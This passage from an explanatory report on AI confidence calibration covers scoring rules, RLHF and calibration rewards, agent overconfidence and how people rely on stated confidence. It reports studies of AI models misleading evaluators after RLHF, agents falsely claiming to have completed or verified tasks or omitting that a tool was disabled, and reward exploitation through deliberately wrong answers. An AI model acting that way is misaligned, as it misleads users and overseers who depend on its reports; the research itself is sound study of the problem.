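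ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*, *N* is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose the assistant's stated confidence is 95% for common bugs and 60% for rare ones. The gaps are 5 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

A low ECE can hide large errors in confidence. If the assistant states 80% confidence in every diagnosis, its ECE is 0, even though it is underconfident by 10 points on common bugs and overconfident by 40 on rare ones. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Another assistant might say 81% for 500 diagnoses, of which 89% are right, and 89% for another 500, of which 81% are right. Its average confidence and accuracy in the 80–90% bin are both 85%, so its ECE is also 0, but a programmer who prefers the more confident diagnoses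 will get the less accurate ones.

The ECE weights each bin by the number of answers in it, so rare failures have little effect on it. If 980 of 1,000 diagnoses are perfectly calibrated and the other 20, in a bin of their own, have a stated confidence of 95% but are right only 45% of the time, the ECE is 0.01. Narrower bins reveal more but make the result noisier. If a bin contains a single answer with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 80%, the gap is 20 points when the answer is right and 80 points when it is wrong. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bins and how many answers were in each.

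### The three parts of the Brier score

Averaged over a set of diagnoses, the Brier score splits into three parts if one groups the diagnoses by stated confidence:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the confidence in each group and the share of its diagnoses that are right. This is Dunn's measure of reliability.
- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share of right diagnoses and the overall share. It is high when confidence separates diagnoses that are likely to be right from those that aren't.
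- *Uncertainty* is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the overall share of right diagnoses. It doesn't depend on what confidence the assistant states.

Dunn uses a two-part version from the statistical literature that replaces the last two parts with *refinement*, which equals uncertainty minus resolution.

The assistant is right 80% of the time, so the uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If its confidence is 90% for common bugs and 40% for rare ones, the resolution is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The table compares this assistant with two others that give the same diagnoses but never vary their confidence.

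| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every bug | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% for common bugs, 40% for rare ones | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 99% for every bug | 0.036 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.196 |

The first two are equally well calibrated, and their scores differ only because of resolution. The third scores worse than the first only because it is miscalibrated.

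Dunn's objection about the birds applies here too. An assistant tested only on easy bugs might say 95% every time and be right 95% of the time. It would have a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than any assistant in the table, but its confidence would not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Brier scores are therefore most useful for comparing systems on the same cases.

### What discrimination is worth

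The difference between 0.16 and 0.12 can matter a great deal to the programmer. Suppose again that a wrong fix does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so *c* = 3*b* and the threshold for applying a fix unchecked is 75%.

If the assistant says 80% for everything, every diagnosis is above the threshold and she applies all 1,000 fixes. Her net gain, compared with checking them all, is

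800*b* − 200 × 3*b* = 200*b*

If the assistant says 90% for common bugs and 40% for rare ones, she applies the 800 fixes for common bugs and checks the rest. Her net gain is

720*b* − 80 × 3*b* = 480*b*

The programmer gains more than twice as much from an assistant with the same diagnoses and equally good calibration. She doesn't have to recognise rare bugs herself, because she can use the assistant's confidence to decide which diagnoses to check.

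The benefit of discrimination depends on the threshold. If the threshold were below 40%, she would apply every fix from either assistant, and if it were above 90%, she would check every fix, so discrimination would make no difference. If it were between 80% and 90%, she would check every fix from the flat assistant and gain nothing from it. For example, if a wrong fix did six times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be about 86%, and she could gain 720*b* − 80 × 6*b* = 240*b* from the assistant that discriminates.

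A signal can also discriminate well without being calibrated, if its figures are too high or too low but in the right order.

### Calibration within subgroups

Even the better assistant may be badly calibrated for some of its users. Suppose half of the 800 common bugs are in Python and half in Java. The assistant diagnoses 392 of the Python bugs correctly (98%) and 328 of the Java bugs (82%), and gives 90% confidence for every diagnosis. It is still calibrated over all 800 bugs, since 720 of the diagnoses (90%) are correct.

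At the threshold of 86%, programmers in both languages apply the fixes unchecked because they see 90%. The Python programmers gain 392*b* − 8 × 6*b* = 344*b*, but the Java programmers lose 104*b*, because 328*b* of benefit comes with 72 × 6*b* = 432*b* of harm. Together they still gain 240*b*, so one can't tell from the overall result that half of them would have been better off checking everything.

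In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called *multicalibration*, which came out of research on fairness in algorithms. It requires a system to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. For each group *G* and each level of confidence *x*,

P(correct | confidence = *x*, case in *G*) ≈ *x*

Multicalibration forces some discrimination, because a system can't give the same confidence to groups in which it is right at very different rates. For example, if the collection of groups includes Python bugs and Java bugs, and the system's accuracy on them differs widely, it can't report 90% confidence for both. The same applies to reporting 80% for both common and rare bugs.

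Someone still has to choose which groups to include in multicalibration, and this choice is a practical form of the graining problem. A system can be multicalibrated across programming languages and still mislead people who work on old code if the groups don't account for the code's age. The system also has to be able to identify the groups from the information it receives. For example, an assistant can't lower its confidence for rare bugs if it can't distinguish them from common ones.

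Small groups also provide little evidence. If the assistant gets 18 out of 20 bugs right in an unusual language, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. That is too wide to show whether its actual accuracy when it states 90% is above or below the programmer's threshold.

### When the cases change

A system calibrated on one set of cases may not be calibrated on another. When the programmer moves to the team that maintains parallel code, where three bugs in five are rare, the assistant's overall accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If it still says 80% for everything and her threshold is still 75%, she will apply all of its fixes. Over 1,000 bugs, she will lose

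600*b* − 400 × 3*b* = −600*b*

The assistant that says 90% for common bugs and 40% for rare ones is still calibrated after the move. She applies only the 400 fixes for common bugs. The 360 correct fixes gain *b* each and the 40 wrong ones lose 3*b* each, so her net gain is 360*b* − 40 × 3*b* = 240*b*.

Dunn's account explains the difference. In his finger example, the 70% rate of breaks among these patients may be an accident, while the 50% and 90% rates for little and severe pain are stable. If so, giving everyone 70% isn't perfectly calibrated, because it would fail on other groups of patients the doctor could easily have seen. The flat 80% has the same problem if the mix of bugs could easily have been different.

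But calibration within groups protects the programmer only against changes in the mix of cases, not against changes in the assistant's accuracy within a group. Suppose a new version of a software library makes common bugs harder to diagnose, so that only 70% of those diagnoses are right, but the assistant still reports 90% confidence. If she goes back to her old team, where 800 of every 1,000 bugs are common, she will apply all 800 of those fixes and expect to gain 480*b*. She will lose 160*b* instead, and she could not have predicted the loss from the assistant's stated confidence or its old test results.

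## How AI systems express confidence, and how well it tracks accuracy

A language model signals its confidence in several ways. It assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, and it will state a figure such as "90% sure" if asked. Its prose can hedge or sound certain. If it works as an agent, it also reports at the end what it has done. These signals arise differently, so the same assistant can be well calibrated by one and badly calibrated by another.

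### Four signals

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token it could write, and the software around it picks one. Training pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text, so they are mainly probabilities about wording. If a model could describe the same bug as an "off-by-one error" or as "the loop stops one step too early", it splits its probability between the two, so a low probability for a sentence may mean only that there are many ways to say the same thing.

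Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and checking whether its answers contradict each other. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses this agreement as a measure of *intrinsic confidence*. If the question is when someone was born, "1961", "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961" all agree. An assistant that attributes a bug to an off-by-one error in nine out of ten attempts has high intrinsic confidence in that diagnosis, but the diagnosis can still be wrong because a model can repeat the same mistake.

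A *stated figure* is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a model giving one has learned how people talk about confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. That conclusion may be too strong. In research described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model computed its confidence while producing the answer, stored it and retrieved it when asked. The stored information also explained differences in the stated figure that token probabilities did not. But the same paper cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a model represents calibration and stated confidence in independent directions. The figure therefore seems to come from something inside the model, but not necessarily from its best estimate of how likely it is to be right.

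*Wording* conveys confidence through hedges such as "probably", phrases such as "I'm positive", and the absence of either. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators put the confidence of an unhedged sentence at between 70% and 85%. To measure the confidence that wording conveys on a large scale, researchers often use another model as a judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) asked Llama 4 Maverick how likely a statement was to be true from the speaker's perspective, given the hedges in it. The judge gave "almost certain" a higher figure than "unlikely", which shows that it ranks hedges sensibly, but its figures could still differ from people's.

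An agent's *completion report* is a message such as "I fixed the loop and all the tests pass". It can be false in two ways. The agent may have run the tests and wrongly concluded that the fix works, which is ordinary overconfidence. Or it may never have run them, in which case the report misstates the evidence. A programmer could catch the second fault by reading the agent's command log, but she would then be doing some of the checking the report was supposed to spare her.

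### When the signals disagree

A model's stated confidence can be much less informative than the probabilities of the tokens in its answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for right answers. The model got 63% right. Its stated confidence scored 0.50 on the pairwise test of discrimination, no better than chance. Its token probabilities scored 0.72, so someone with access to them could have sorted right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

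The token probabilities were still far too high, with an expected calibration error of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer in its reasoning before writing it out, so it assigns the written answer a high probability even if the reasoning was shaky.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a similar split between stated confidence and token probabilities in models that are small by current standards (3 to 9 billion parameters). When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, these models gave a number close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether their answers were right or wrong. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

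Models' wording doesn't closely match their internal uncertainty either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes a score for how well the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's intrinsic confidence, averaged equally over all levels of confidence. A perfect match scores 1, and state-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. If the score for a claim is one minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, a model that never hedged would score about 0.5, because its wording would always convey 100% confidence while its intrinsic confidence averaged 50%. Current models would then score only somewhat better than a model that never hedged.

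In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were overconfident, and that a simple rescaling of their probabilities largely corrected this. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether their own answers were true, and found that the probability the models assigned to "true" was a useful guide to whether the answers were correct. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after its initial training, but matched it less closely after the later training that made it a helpful assistant. These models are out of date, but the GPT-4 result suggested that a developer can damage calibration while improving a product.

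### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident errors to two stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that a model which does this well will make errors even if the text contains none.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier that sorts possible outputs into valid ones and errors. It counts an output as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate then has a lower limit:

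error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid outputs and |E| is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the outputs it classifies as valid and how often those outputs occur in the training text. It measures a kind of calibration to the text, not to the chance that an answer is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small.

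Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. If the training text doesn't mention someone's birthday, no pattern can reveal it, so the classifier's misclassification rate is close to one half and the limit on the error rate is close to 1. A related result implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

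A model could avoid all these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would imitate its training text poorly. Later training could teach it to say so only when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so it should guess even when *p* is 1/365.

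Suppose two coding assistants, each as accurate as the one in the bug example, are tested on its 1,000 bugs. The first always answers and scores 800 points, with 200 mistakes. The second says "I don't know" to every rare bug, so it scores only 720 points but makes 80 mistakes. A league table based on this test would rank the first assistant higher, and a developer who chose by score would release it, even though it guesses on rare bugs and makes more than twice as many mistakes.

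#### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile on average when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) and simplifying gives *p* > *t*. The instruction and the penalty therefore recommend the same policy. (For a confidence target of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

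The table gives the total scores on the 1,000 bugs under different targets.

| Confidence target | Penalty per wrong answer | Answers every bug | Answers only common bugs | Answers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 800 | 720 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 600 | 640 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 200 | 480 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 | −3,000 | −800 | 0 |

At 50% and 75%, the assistant that admits ignorance about rare bugs scores best. At 95%, neither kind of diagnosis is accurate enough, so the best policy is to say "I don't know" to everything. The scores at 75% match the programmer's net gains at a decision threshold of 75%, because the penalty follows the same formula.

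Kalai and colleagues point out that if a question doesn't state the confidence target, a model has to trade errors against omissions without knowing how they are weighed, and no single model does best in general unless it is always right. If the question states the target, the best policy at every value is to answer when the chance of being right is above the target and otherwise say "I don't know". They call this *behavioural calibration*. Researchers can test for it by varying the target and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

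Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten popular tests. Nine, including SWE-bench, used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They therefore doubt that a few separate hallucination tests will help much, since a model that guesses would still score higher on the others. They want developers of the mainstream tests to change the scoring. They support this proposal with theory and the survey of tests, but ran no experiment to see whether new scoring produces a more candid model.

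Right-or-wrong grading also explains guessing better than it explains an assured tone. If the diagnosis is correct, "I'm only 40% sure, but I think it's a timing error" would normally earn the same point as "I think it's a timing error." Since the grading neither rewards nor penalizes the warning, the pressure on tone must come from something else.

### What human raters reward

One likely source is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell which of two diagnoses is right, they may choose the one that seems more complete or more expert. The reward model then learns to give such answers high scores, and the language model learns to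 produce them.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward fluency and confidence and penalise answers that admit uncertainty. Its case rests on argument, and older measurements support only the second claim. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and of doubt in answers that raters had chosen or rejected. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected answers, so the raters weren't drawn to emphatic language, but they did dislike hedging. A reward model's scores followed the same pattern, averaging 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and less still for hedged ones. Even so, models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models without that training did the opposite. A bias against hedging would be enough to produce the flat, uniform tone of the assistant in the bug example.

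*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that models trained with RLHF were also overconfident when they stated their confidence as a figure. This held on all five of the paper's question sets, which included arithmetic problems and science questions. Every reward model tested gave higher scores to answers with high confidence figures attached, though the effect was stronger in some than in others.

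In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), language models rewarded according to an imperfect model of human approval got better at persuading evaluators that wrong answers were right. Evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less when the reward depended on whether the answers were correct. On programming tasks, where that reward required a program to pass all its tests, evaluators even became better calibrated. Developers have changed their methods since 2024, so these studies are better evidence of how the bias arises than of how strong it is now.

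Rewarding correct answers instead of raters' approval reduces a model's incentive to impress raters, but it brings back the incentive to guess, because answers are again graded only as right or wrong. Neither method rewards a model for saying how likely it is to be right.

### Recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and scored it with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

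A model can easily be far more accurate than a random guesser while its stated confidence is a worse guide to its accuracy. Suppose each question has four options. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19. A model that gets 70% of the answers right but always states 99% confidence gets about 0.29, which is worse.

The main figures on hallucination and abstention in the newest models come from the models' developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, when asked factual questions it must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is higher than that of every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher, a difference within the margin of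 error.

If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the extra answers were right only about half the time. Answers with that accuracy gain nothing under a 50% confidence target and lose points under a 75% one. The newer model is more knowledgeable in one sense, but a user with a lot to lose from errors might prefer the older one. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model called Mythos Preview, includes not guessing when confidence is low in the company's definition of honesty. Mythos 5.1 seems to have moved slightly toward guessing.

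OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates Astra on conversations in which people flagged factual errors by the company's earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. The Next Web (2026), citing OpenAI, reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2%. The comparison may favor a new model because earlier models went wrong in these conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in them are much higher than in ordinary use. A lower error rate makes Astra more reliable, but it doesn't show whether Astra sounds any less sure when it makes one of its remaining errors.

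#### Agents

An agent's confidence matters more than a chatbot's in one respect, because people often delegate a whole task and see only the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. All the results showed overconfidence. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time.

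An engineer who believed those predictions would give the agent 100 tasks, expect 77 successes and get 22. With an average gap of 55 points, the Brier score must be at least 0.55² ≈ 0.30, where lower is better, even if the agent assigns much higher probabilities to the tasks it completes than to those it fails. An agent that gave every task a 50% chance of success would score 0.25.

Agents tended to discriminate better before starting a task than when reviewing the finished work, even though they had less information beforehand, but the difference was not always statistically significant. One possible explanation is that rereading its own argument for a solution makes an agent more confident in it. Consistent with this, the estimates were best calibrated when Kaddour and colleagues told the agents to look for bugs instead of simply assessing the result. A programmer can do the same by asking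 an agent what is wrong with its patch before asking whether the patch works.

There is also evidence that an agent's internal state contains information missing from what it writes. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict success from three small open models' *internal representations*, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. One of their methods summarises how these numbers change during a task, and the other uses their values when the agent chooses an action. On tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, both predicted success better than methods based on the generated text and its probabilities. Most users of commercial agents can't see the internal representations, so they couldn't apply these methods themselves, but the companies that run the agents could.

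The published figures on how often the leading commercial agents falsely report completing a task again come from developers. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading statements, such as false claims to have completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI disabled the search tool that a task required and counted how often the model's final message didn't mention this. Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

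These are real improvements if they hold up outside the companies' own tests, but a programmer can't tell from a ratio how far to believe a report. A fourfold drop could be a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI also warns that the tasks were selected to produce dishonesty and run without its usual instructions against deceiving users, so even the underlying rates would not describe everyday use.

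### Repairing confidence after training

The simplest remedy for miscalibration is to adjust the model's probabilities without retraining it. *Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues used in 2017, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Developers choose the number that works best on a set of questions held back from training.

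Applying the same adjustment to the confidence of every answer can bring average confidence into line with average accuracy, but it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant reports 99% confidence for every bug but is right 80% of the time, a perfect adjustment would make it report 80% for every bug. The adjustment also depends on the questions used to choose it, so it may be wrong for a different mix.

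Another remedy aims to change how a model words its answers without changing the answers themselves. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples a model's answers repeatedly and translates their level of agreement into a hedge. The hedge can be a phrase added at the end, or a second model can work it into the sentence. Training on these rewritten answers teaches the model to hedge in a single attempt, without repeated sampling. The method's weakness is that it ties the wording to consistency, so an assistant that gives the same wrong diagnosis every time will learn to sound sure of it.

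### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), has the model reason about a question, give an answer, analyse what it might have got wrong, and state its confidence *q* as a number between 0 and 1. It then receives

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is the ordinary reward for being right. The second part subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence.

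If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, and any other figure lowers the average reward. The first term grows with *p*, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the average reward. For a rare bug with *p* = 0.4, the assistant's average reward would be 0.16 if it stated 40% and about −0.19 if it stated 99%. Under the ordinary reward, the average would be 0.4 whatever confidence it stated.

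RLCR has to reward both correctness and calibration. A model rewarded only for its Brier score could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew were wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest that earlier methods which rewarded calibration alone could be exploited this way. Under RLCR, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero, while an honest attempt with probability *p* of being correct gets *p*² on average.

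The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% stated confidence, would earn 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average. The model would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for proper scores whose penalties stay within suitable limits, such as the Brier score.

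Unlike Kalai and colleagues' penalty, the RLCR reward gives a model no reason to say "I don't know", because *p*² is never negative. When the model is unsure, it should still give its best guess with a low confidence figure, which leaves the user to apply her own threshold.

#### Results in and out of the training domain

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of the same multi-paragraph questions, from the HotpotQA set. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on more questions of this kind and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table gives the discrimination and expected calibration error (ECE) of each source of confidence.

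| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: right | Discrimination | ECE | Other sets: right | Discrimination | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
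| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward appears to have stated almost 100% confidence every time. It got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and its calibration error was 0.37, which is what constant certainty would produce. Its calibration error was lower than the original model's only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ordinary training made calibration worse.

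RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also did slightly better than a separate classifier, a second full-sized model trained only to predict whether the first one was right. On the six unfamiliar datasets, RLCR had the best calibration and discrimination of the methods in the table.

Having the model analyse its own uncertainty accounted for part of the improvement, but training with the RLCR reward contributed more. Telling the RLCR model to skip this analysis raised its error on HotpotQA to 0.09. Prompting the model trained with the ordinary reward to include the analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

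The results for mathematics were more mixed. Training with RLCR on 15,000 problems reduced the calibration error on mathematics questions from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier did equally well and had better discrimination (0.78 against 0.67). A variant that first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated than plain RLCR, with errors of 0.08 in mathematics and 0.18 in other subjects, but its accuracy in those other subjects was lower (43.8% against 50.9%).

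These experiments used one fairly small model and questions with short answers that a program could mark. Many requests to an assistant have no such answer, so the reward cannot be computed for them. The method also trains the confidence number given after the answer, and the experiments did not test whether the answer's wording became less assured when that number was low.

Unfamiliar subjects are a bigger problem. Even after RLCR, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. Its calibration error on the six other sets was 0.21, meaning that its stated confidence and accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average. When a new library version made common bugs harder to diagnose, a similar gap, between 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy, turned the programmer's expected gain into a loss.

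## How people interpret an AI system's confidence

Good calibration helps the programmer only if it affects what she does. She has to notice that the assistant sounds unsure, judge how unsure it is, compare this with her own view of the bug and decide whether to check the fix. If she later finds out whether the diagnosis was right, she can adjust how she treats the next one. Researchers have found that people make mistakes at each of these steps.

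Most of their experiments count two kinds of mistake, *overreliance* (following wrong advice) and *underreliance* (rejecting correct advice). These are easy to count, but they differ from unwarranted reliance and unwarranted doubt, because a person can have good grounds for following advice that turns out to be wrong. The counts are most useful for comparing groups of people who received equally accurate advice.

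### Noticing how sure the system is

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence that the models were right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers showed each of 301 people in the United States 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. Participants did not see the token probabilities that the researchers used to measure the models' confidence.

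In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. On the pairwise test of discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance, the models' token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities were a fair guide to which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information to participants. The participants' confidence was also much less well calibrated than the models', mainly because, on the multiple-choice questions, they overestimated how often the models were right.

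The size of that overestimate depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Suppose someone has learned that a chatbot gets about 80% of everyday questions right, and so gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct. She would look overconfident in this experiment, even though her estimate is accurate for everyday questions. The choice of questions is less able to explain the poor discrimination, because discrimination doesn't depend on people's average confidence.

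Readers who see no signal of doubt use other features of the text, such as its length. In a second experiment, with 179 participants, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third kind only named the answer and stated how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A page of reasoning about the loop on line 47 might therefore make the programmer more confident in the diagnosis without helping her tell whether it is right.

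Experts can be drawn to the wrong features of an AI system's explanation too. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Agents whose explanations showed a good understanding of the question were more likely to be right. But the players' choices were more closely related to surface features, such as whether an explanation contained quotations or resembled the question in wording. The only feature among the best predictors of both a right answer and the players' choice was whether the explanation cited specific evidence from the question.

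### Interpreting words and numbers

People do respond when an AI system hedges. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose at each step, for all three models.

The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to fit the model's token probabilities. People's calibration and discrimination were both better with these responses than with the default explanations. But this was a simulation, and no participant used a model whose hedges were consistently informative, so nobody could learn to depend on them, or grow tired of them and stop reading them.

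Numbers are more precise than phrases, but people disagree about what a given number means. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out that researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in some studies and medium in others. They avoided this problem in their own experiment by using the labels high, medium and low.

Users may also assume that an AI system's stated confidence is accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their own answer. The system was right 70% of the time for all three groups of participants, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80%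 for the third.

After ten practice photographs with no feedback, participants said whether they thought their system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident system and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing at random. Most thought the system's confidence was about right.

### Weighing advice against one's own view

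When the programmer and the assistant disagree, she has to compare its chance of being right with her own. Suppose there are three possible causes of a bug. She is right with probability *u* and the assistant with probability *a*, their mistakes are independent, and each is equally likely to pick either of the two wrong causes. If they name different causes, the odds that the assistant is right rather than the programmer are

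*a*(1 − *u*) / *u*(1 − *a*)

This is greater than 1 whenever *a* is greater than *u*, so she should go with whichever of them is more likely to be right on bugs like this one.

Suppose she is right 75% of the time and the assistant 70%, but the assistant reports 80% confidence. If she accepts that figure, the odds seem to be 4 to 3 in favour of the assistant's answer, so she drops her own. The real odds are 9 to 7 in favour of hers. Her confidence in herself matters as much as her confidence in the assistant, because she would make the same mistake if the assistant correctly reported 70% and she thought she was right only 60% of the time.

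Fregosi and colleagues tested how much a confidence label affects this comparison. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw advice from a simulated AI system, and could then revise their answers. The advice was right for 50% of the puzzles, compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

For eight puzzles, the confidence label was appropriate (high for right advice or low for wrong advice), and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. For seven puzzles, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Participants who started with a wrong answer and received right advice labelled as low confidence were more likely to stay wrong than to accept the advice. Participants were also more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice when the advice was labelled as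 high confidence than when it was labelled as low confidence.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, but Fregosi and colleagues apply the term to individual labels, calling the helpful ones calibrated and the unhelpful ones miscalibrated. A calibrated system is right on one in five of the answers to which it gives 20% confidence, and they would count each of those correct answers as miscalibrated. Their study is closer to a test of discrimination, because it compares labels that always point the right way with labels that always point the wrong way. Real systems fall in between. Every participant also saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference in results between the two kinds of label could come from the puzzles.

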